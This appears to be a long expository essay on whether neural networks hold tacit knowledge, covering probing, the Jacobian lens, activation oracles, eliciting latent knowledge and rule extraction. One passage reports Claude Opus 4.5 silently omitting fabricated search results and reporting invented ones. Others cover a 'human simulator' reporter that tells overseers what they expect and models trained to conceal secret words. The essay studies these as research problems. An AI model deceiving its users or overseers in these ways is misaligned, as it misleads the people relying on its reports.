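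In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with complete models on six tasks that require little knowledge beyond the picture. They paired each of four encoders with the same language model and left the encoder's weights unchanged. The table shows the results for the encoder DINOv2. The last column gives the complete model's score when given a blank picture.

| Task | Options | Encoder alone | Complete model | Blank picture |
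|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two photographs of a scene | 4 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a body part or similar feature across two objects | 4 | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same use, such as handles | 4 | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match a painting's style | 2 | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the picture of a different object | 3 or 4 | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

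For the first three tasks, the researchers compared the encoder's numbers for the marked point with its numbers for each of the four options and took the most similar option as the encoder's answer. This needed no training, so no probe could have learned the task. Only judging distance required a trained readout. But the researchers had built the right comparison into the method, whereas the language model had to find the marked points and work out from a question what to compare.

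Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. The same readouts worked about as well on the hidden states after the projector and through nearly all the layers of the language model, so the information was reaching the language model. Adding vectors to the prompt and training them on 1,000 examples helped very little. They then separately fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped most, and it also increased the model's attention to the marked points.

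More recent work supports the view that unused information is a large part of the problem. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated that the hidden states of LLaVA, a vision-language model, contained the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of its errors, or at least 77.5% after allowing for mistakes by their probes. For a Qwen model, the figures were 70.0% and 61.0%. Although this makes the language model a bottleneck, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that it could also largely make up for visual features they had deliberately weakened.

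Missing names may explain some of the failures. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), vision-language models do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when probes find enough information about both. Once a shape has a name, a model can compare names instead of shapes. The models resemble the nurse who has no word for a patient's colour, except that she could still point to the shade on a chart, while they also fail at choosing between four marked points, which is a kind of pointing.

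Some failures may reflect a bias toward certain answers rather than a deeper problem. Fu and colleagues' models favoured certain answers, and favoured much the same ones when shown a blank picture. A model that nearly always chooses the letter B may still score the right letter slightly higher than it usually does, so subtracting its usual scores could recover the answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that if such a correction closes a gap, the gap is not evidence of a deeper failure.

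Either way, most of the visual information in these models barely affected their answers, so it isn't tacit knowledge in the way a speaker's grammar is.

### Changing what the probe reads

To test whether the model uses the tense in the two-activation example, researchers could erase it by replacing 3 and 1 with 2 and 2. If the model then confused "walks" with "walked", it had probably been using the difference between the activations.

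If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the same information might also be present elsewhere in the hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. Researchers can check whether the information is gone by training a new probe after the removal. A large effect can also mislead if the altered hidden state is unlike any that the model normally computes. Swapping is safer than erasing here. For example, changing 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 gives the hidden state for "She walks home", which the model has computed before.

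Choo and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, and they acknowledge that their models may not use the information the probes decoded to choose a tool. Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning shows that a language model can learn to use visual information, but it doesn't show that the model was already using it.

### Which information a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used interventions to separate the information that a model can report from information that it only uses. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the hidden state for each word in the model's vocabulary. They calculated how a small change in one layer's hidden state changes the final layer's, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result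 over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying a hidden state by J, and then by the weights that normally turn the final layer into words, gives every word a score. A high score means that the hidden state tends to make the model output that word, now or later, in a wide range of contexts. Without the averaging, the scores would also reflect peculiarities of the particular input text.

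In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the hidden state, the model answered "rugby". This is not surprising, because they had built the lens from effects on words. A stricter test started from concept vectors like those in Lindsey's injection experiments. Gurnee and colleagues split each vector into two parts, one made up of a few lens directions and the other containing the remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

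The lens directions also affect reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, and the lens showed "spider", which was not in the prompt. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to "6". Such swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts.

But much of the model's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on them. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information that kept it writing in Spanish must therefore have taken another form.

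An experiment on line length comes closer to tacit knowledge. The model continued passages broken into lines of a certain width, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. The lens showed no numbers while it did this. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered, in one case, "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The results were similar for eleven passages.

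The model used the width to guide its writing in a form that the lens could not read, yet it could state the width when asked. It may have put that same information into words, or it may have counted again to answer. In the second case, its report would be accurate but not based on the count that controlled the line breaks. Researchers could test this by altering that count and checking whether the stated number changed too.

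The lens covers only words that are single tokens, so a model might still be able to use a phrase to report a concept that the lens does not show. The lens gives meaningful results only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. This fits the earlier finding that preferences stored too late in the network can guide choices without appearing in the model's reports.

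### Models that answer questions about activations

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. The reader model's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, after the reader's second layer, the researchers add an activation vector from the other model:

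h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Here h is the reader's own hidden state, v is the added vector, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it. The readers trained on about a million examples. In some, they answered questions about instructions that the other model had received. In others, they answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, or predicted the words before or after the activations.

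Because the reader is a language model, it can give a plausible answer without using the activations. Even when its answer depends on the activations, it can reflect the reader's own knowledge instead of the other model's. For example, if a researcher asks whether the other model treats a statement as true, the reader might recover the statement from the activations and then use its own knowledge to judge whether the statement is true.

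The best way to check that a reader is using the activations is to ask it about something that is neither in the text nor in its own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of one model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The reader had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading hidden states. A reader that always guessed the same word could be right about only one of the 20 models, or 5%, so the activations must have contributed.

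The reader was still wrong 79% of the time on this task. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented answers, vagueness and the lack of any way to verify faithfulness among the problems with such readers. Its proposed remedies include training on better conversations and using activations from several layers. A user can at least repeat a question with activations from an unrelated text or from the model before fine-tuning. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the reader.

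The secret words were also not tacit knowledge. Like the poker player, the models could state what they had been trained to conceal. They often revealed their secrets when prompted to complete a sentence such as "The secret is", and this sort of prompting worked better than the reader on one of the three kinds of secret tested.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A reader model also needs someone to supply the right answers during training. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) why this is a problem when a model has learned things that people can't check.

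Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action, and people choose actions whose predicted footage looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but the system might have inferred that the diamond was gone, because it had to predict what the thief would do.

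The obvious solution is to train a reporter, a second network that takes the system's hidden states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label the cases that they can judge. The argument then goes as follows:

1. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds out what the system has inferred about the diamond and reports it.
2. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.
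3. In every training case where people judge correctly, the two give the same answer, so training cannot tell them apart.
4. Where a trick has fooled the people who supply the labels, the human simulator matches the labels and the direct translator does not.
5. Training may therefore produce a human simulator, which will say that the diamond is safe in just the cases where people most need to be told otherwise.

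Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a trick fools them in ten. The direct translator agrees with 990 of the labels and the human simulator agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the human simulator even though it is the worse reporter. Removing the ten wrong labels would leave the two tied, so training still wouldn't favour the direct translator.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered ways to break the tie, such as penalising complicated reporters. But they argued that the human simulator might be the simpler of the two, since the system could represent the world in terms very unlike a person's, and translating those terms into human ones might be harder than predicting what a person would think. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case and did not find one. They did not claim that training would produce a human simulator.

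### Truth without labels

If human labels cause the problem, one response is to do without them. Collin Burns and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and recorded a model's hidden state for each. They then trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, using only the fact that exactly one of the two is true:

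loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5. A probe that gave 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" would have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gave 0.5 to both would have a loss of 0.25. The researchers also subtracted the average hidden state of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's hidden state, and did the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe could not simply detect the word at the end.

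Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when prompts led a model to give wrong answers. However, swapping "true" and "false" throughout would leave the loss essentially unchanged, so other information is needed to determine which label is which.

A more serious difficulty is that many features besides truth come in opposite pairs. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", to the end of the statements, and the probe often learned to tell those words apart. When the prompt included the opinion of an invented character called Alice, the probe could pick up her opinion instead of the truth. A probe that does this closely resembles the human simulator, which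 also reports what somebody believes.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also found that probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did badly when the statements contained "not". A probe that detected truth would have worked on these statements too. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced the failure to a second direction in the hidden states, along which the positions of true and false statements are reversed for negated sentences. Training a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences let it find the direction that separates true from false in both.

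Alex Mallen and colleagues built a closer imitation of the vault in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on prompts without Bob. Probes on the middle layers usually still found the right answer when Bob's name made the model give a wrong one. Right answers were harder to tell from wrong ones when the prompt included Bob, and the best probing method closed 89% of that gap, or 75% on questions harder than those used in training. This method used labelled answers, so avoiding labels cannot explain its success.

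These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew the right answers to the questions they had taught the models to answer wrongly. In the vault example, nobody can check the answers. A probe trained on easy questions might carry over to hard ones there, or it might have learned what people generally believe, which matches the truth on easy questions.

The Jacobian lens needs no labels for truth either. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", while the model left those results out of its reply and reported invented ones instead. An auditor would have learned something the model did not tell the user. But the lens can show only what a single word in the model's vocabulary can express, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried most about systems that represent the world in terms people have no words for.

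## Turning learned judgements into rules that others can use

When a judge can't name the cue she uses, someone else may be able to find and describe it. Biederman and Shiffrar did this for chick sexers, and novices who read their description for a minute became much better at the task. Such a description succeeds if other people can use it to make the judgement, even if it didn't come from the judge's self-report.

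### Cues that specialists had missed

Some image classifiers detect things that specialists did not know were visible. Eye doctors routinely look at photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but could not tell from them whether a patient was male or female. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could. They trained networks on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups of patients. The area under the curve (AUC) for predicting sex was 0.97, which means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

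Doctors don't need a photograph to find out a patient's sex, but the network's success raised the question of which features it had used. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a similar classifier that clinicians built without writing any code. It correctly classified 86.5% of photographs from the collection used in training and 78.6% of photographs from another hospital. At that hospital, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests that the classifier uses the fovea, but the result shows only where to look, as Carlson's circles did for chicks, and not what to look for.

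The cue for race has been harder to name. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks could predict patients' recorded race from several kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, a task radiologists cannot do. They tested body mass, breast density and disease as explanations, but each predicted race poorly. They could not trace the cue to one region of the image, and networks still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognise the anatomy.

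*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at a new institution, but they predicted race less accurately, and that performance did not carry over well there. The networks seemed to be detecting other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data. This may not explain the X-ray results, but it shows why a cue may have no useful name. If the networks rely on a mixture of characteristics that varies between hospitals, describing the mixture at one hospital would not help anyone at another.

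Researchers have found features that people could learn for recognising sex from retinal photographs. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on this task and used visualisation tools to see which parts of a picture influenced it. They turned what they saw into written hypotheses and tested these on other photographs. Several held up, including the hypothesis that men's eyes tended to have longer and more branched blood vessels.

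They then taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63 (psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large). An effect size compares the improvement with the spread of people's scores, so it does not measure how accurate the ophthalmologists became. Their success also does not show that the network used the same features. The researchers used the visualisations to decide where to look, but the features passed the tests because they differ between men and women, so they would have passed even if the network had ignored them.

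### Teaching chess by example

People can also learn from a machine without anyone stating its rule. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

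AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's hidden states, as a linear probe does. To find the concept behind a plan, they looked for a vector v that gave higher scores to the positions AlphaZero was aiming for than to positions on lines that its search had rejected. Many vectors can do this, so they chose the one with the smallest value of

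|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

Minimising this sum sets most of the entries to zero, which helps to keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

They then discarded most of the vectors, keeping only those for concepts that were both teachable and new. A teachable concept had to help another AI agent that did not already have it. A new one had to contain information present in the hidden states for AlphaZero's games but not in those for human games. The human games covered a wider variety of positions, so the difference did not arise simply because AlphaZero had played more varied chess.

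The grandmasters tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried again with new positions. In one position, most strong players would press their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead makes a quiet queen move and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

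All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the training. But the study had only four players, and no control group that studied the same number of positions without seeing AlphaZero's choices. The players might have improved through practice, or by learning to expect a surprising answer. Schut and colleagues also never put the concepts into words for the players. They thought some of AlphaZero's ideas might need a new vocabulary, and relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. The players therefore learned much as an apprentice chick sexer does, except that the researchers had chosen their examples by searching a network's hidden states.

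### Compressing a classifier into a scorecard

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, tried to write down the whole rule that a classifier follows. They fine-tuned small language models to sort texts, for example into spam and ordinary messages, and then looked for a short rule that would give the same answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Read the model's hidden states with the Jacobian lens, which gives every word a score. For each text, list the words that score highest anywhere in the middle and later layers, leaving out the names of the categories themselves.
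2. Find the words that best separate the model's two answers. If "cash" appears in the lens for 70% of the messages the model calls spam and 5% of the others, its score is 65 points.
3. Keep the best few words and fit a rule that predicts the model's answers from them.
4. Fix the rule and test it on new texts.

The rule can be a scorecard,

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

where each c is 1 if that word appeared in the lens and 0 if it did not, and the answer depends on whether z is above zero. This is the logistic judge with 16 cues. The rule can also be a logical statement with at most five terms, such as "'click' or 'cash', and not 'happy'". The table shows how often each kind of rule gave the same answer as the model. The last column is for a scorecard based on 16 words that actually occur in the texts.

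| Task | Five-term rule | 16-word scorecard | Scorecard using words in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Formal or informal | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Toxic comments | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Film reviews | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Positive or negative posts | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |

A single word from the lens matched 76.7% of the models' answers on average, and 16 words matched 88.8%. Always giving the more common answer would have matched between 50% and 57%. The method did worse on a three-way test of hateful language, where the scorecard matched 66.0% of the model's answers and the words in the text matched 65.3%.

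A rule could agree with a model just because both are usually right, so Gao and colleagues looked at 281 texts that the models had misclassified. The scorecards made the same mistake on 66.2% of these, while the scorecards that used words in the text did so on 50.9%. The researchers also deleted the words that had triggered the most influential term in the rule. This moved the model's answer in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than deleting random words did. The rules capture something about how the models decide, though a deletion can affect several terms at once.

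But a person who had the scorecard could not use it. Its terms look like ordinary words, but over 90% of the time that one appeared in the lens, the word itself was not in the text. In the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the lens showed "amazing" at the word "soooo". Someone with only the text would have to guess when this happened. To solve this, Gao and colleagues trained another network, with 33 million weights, to predict the terms from the text. With its predictions in place of the lens, the same scorecards matched 91.1% of the original models' answers. This was better than with the real terms, although the new network got all 16 terms right for only 18.4% of the texts, because its errors tended to push the score towards the original model's answer. The scorecard fits on an index card, but most of the skill lies in detecting its terms, which a neural network still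 does.

### Describing what expert teachers do

Another approach asks a language model to describe how experts behave, without using hidden states. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used online conversations in which tutors taught mathematics to young children. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake. A novice tutor had replied at the time, and an expert teacher later wrote the reply they would have given.

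Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

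The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and gave each of them one set of guidance or none. Each person replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and they subtracted the novice's average score from the expert's.

| Guidance | Novices | Expert's lead over novice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
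| Steps written from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps written from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who read the eight steps scored about as well as the experts. They scored half a point higher than novices who read the framework from the interviews, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that experts know more than they can tell.

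The scores support a narrower conclusion. The eight steps scored clearly higher than the interview framework on caring, by 0.82 points, but not on usefulness. The steps begin with acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interview framework lists encouragement as only one of many options. Experienced teachers could surely say that they encourage children. They may not have emphasized it because the interviewers wanted to know how they decide what kind of help to give, and a framework for classifying decisions is not the best advice a teacher could write for a beginner.

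To test whether the eight steps were only generic advice, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies using different guides. Replies based on a college's web page about correcting students in any subject scored as well overall as replies based on the eight steps. The eight-step replies scored 0.40 points higher for usefulness but lower for caring. Reading the conversations therefore seems to have added something specific to mathematics teaching, at least when a model like GPT-4o uses the steps.

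The scoring is also open to question. Experienced tutors and GPT-4o ranked replies similarly for caring (correlation 0.79), but less similarly for usefulness (0.54). Replies that GPT-4o wrote using the eight steps scored higher than the experts' own. The guide may have improved on the experts, or the scores may measure something other than expertise. The study did not measure whether children learned more.

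Following the eight steps also requires some of the skill they are meant to pass on. The first step is to read the child's answer carefully and identify the specific mistake. An expert can do this quickly because she has seen the mistake many times. Ryle pointed out that people can consult a rule well or badly. This rule does not tell a novice how to recognise a misunderstanding.

### How much of a preference survives in words

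Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much is lost when someone writes a judgement down. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged, such as stories readers had voted for, scientific papers conferences had accepted and jokes that had won prizes. They divided these into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields and built three models for each task.

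The simplest model uses only checks that a computer program can carry out, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. Another adds criteria written in words, such as "no stumbles when read aloud", and a language model scores each text on them. The full model learns directly from the texts and people's verdicts, so it can use cues that nobody has named. The share of the preference that the written criteria capture is

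articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories, the written criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Guessing would reach 0.5, so the criteria achieved 0.165/0.292, or 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing.

The written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. The researchers had expected a lower figure for humour, where criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about votes for jokes. The criteria captured least where many people had contributed to a verdict. In peer review, they captured 64% of the preference for prizewinning papers, which a few experts choose, but 58% of the preference shown by citations. Across 28 tasks, the share that the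 criteria missed tended to rise with the number of people judging (correlation 0.46), which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

Such a gap could simply mean that the researchers had not found the right criteria, so they used four automatic methods to search for more. For short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed in a similar way. If a new search finds almost nothing unfamiliar, few are left to find. Better wording and better judges would also have helped only slightly.

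The full model could also have had an unfair advantage, because it can learn cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. Spangher and colleagues searched for such cues and corrected for them. For short stories, they put the share missing from the written criteria at 34–43%.

The gap affects which texts a model would choose. When the full model and the criteria picked different papers as the most cited in a group, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. Two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, and noticed that many were clear or original, or ended with a twist. But adding these qualities to the criteria closed very little of the gap, because a word such as "original" names a quality but gives no way to detect it.

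Spangher and colleagues avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, but did not show that the full model learned what the human judges knew. Computers found or refined all the criteria, and nobody asked an experienced editor to write a set for the study. A language model also scored every text, so a criterion that an editor could apply but the language model could not would count as unstated. And some verdicts are poor evidence of preference, since people cite papers for many reasons besides liking them.

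### The argument that tacit knowledge is unwritable

The missing share might be impossible to write down. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for a strong version of this claim:

1. Suppose that rules people can read could completely describe what a language model does.
2. A set of such rules is equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said.
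3. Expert systems have proved weaker than language models.
4. So no set of readable rules can cover everything that a language model does.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules leave out.

The weak point is the third step. The expert systems people built were weaker, but that doesn't show that every possible one would be. Their builders relied on what specialists could say in interviews, whereas Gao and colleagues and Delavari and colleagues obtained their rules by studying behaviour and hidden states. The conclusion also goes further than the argument, because even if rules cannot cover everything, the part they miss need not be the valuable part. A spam filter is valuable because it catches spam, and a five-term rule gave the same answer as the model on 98% of messages.

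Cheng also uses the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, to explain why rules should fail. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed. All these factors vary continuously and depend on one another. On Cheng's account, "if–then" rules are therefore the wrong kind of description for such a skill, however many there are. He contrasts this with the usual view that tacit knowledge has too many details to list.

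But people can use equations to write down relations between continuous quantities. In the experiments with striped discs, a disc might belong to category A if its width plus half its tilt came to more than 40. The width it needs then depends on its tilt, so the two are coupled in Cheng's sense, but the rule takes one line. Cook Ding's skill involves many more variables, but that is a difference in quantity, which is the explanation Cheng wants to replace. Enough "if–then" rules can also approximate a continuous relation as closely as anyone likes. Cheng concedes at one point that a thick enough manual could in theory describe Cook Ding's skill, and that the difficulty is practical, but he later says that writing it down is impossible in principle.

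### Rules that people can and cannot use

Cheng's claim looks different depending on how long the rule is and who has to apply it. For some valuable judgements, people can use a short rule based on cues such as the contour of a chick's bead or the features of the retina that ophthalmologists learned to recognise. People have written these cues down, so tacit knowledge is not unwritable in principle. But a short rule usually leaves something out. The contour rule, for example, doesn't fully cover rare types of chick.

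A longer rule could include the exceptions, as the album that Biederman and Shiffrar proposed would. A sexer with enough time could look up each bird in the album, but she has about half a second, so she would still have to learn the types by practice. A complete rule can be too slow to use, which is probably the most common reason a manual does not replace an apprenticeship. Cheng is right that reading often cannot replace practice, and the experiments with striped discs also suggest this. But the need for practice limits how well people can use a rule and does not stop anyone from writing one.

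The short stories are the best evidence for Cheng's view. Adding criteria had almost stopped helping, though the list still did not account for a large part of the preference. But the search covered only criteria that a language model could propose and apply, one at a time, to a whole story, so it cannot rule out a description of the preference in other terms.

A trained network's weights, together with the arithmetic that uses them, are always a complete description of it. Anyone who carried out the arithmetic would get exactly the network's answers. The models that Gao and colleagues studied most closely have about 0.8 billion weights, so a person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need roughly 25 years to process a single token. Cheng reasonably excludes such a description because people cannot read it, but his boundary therefore depends on human patience, memory and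 available tools. For example, a person with only the text could not use a scorecard with 16 terms, but it became usable once a small network could supply the terms.

A rule that nobody can apply by hand may still be useful for teaching. No grandmaster could work through AlphaZero's network to calculate the score that one of Schut and colleagues' vectors gives a position. But the researchers could use the vectors to find positions that illustrated the same idea, and the grandmasters could study those.
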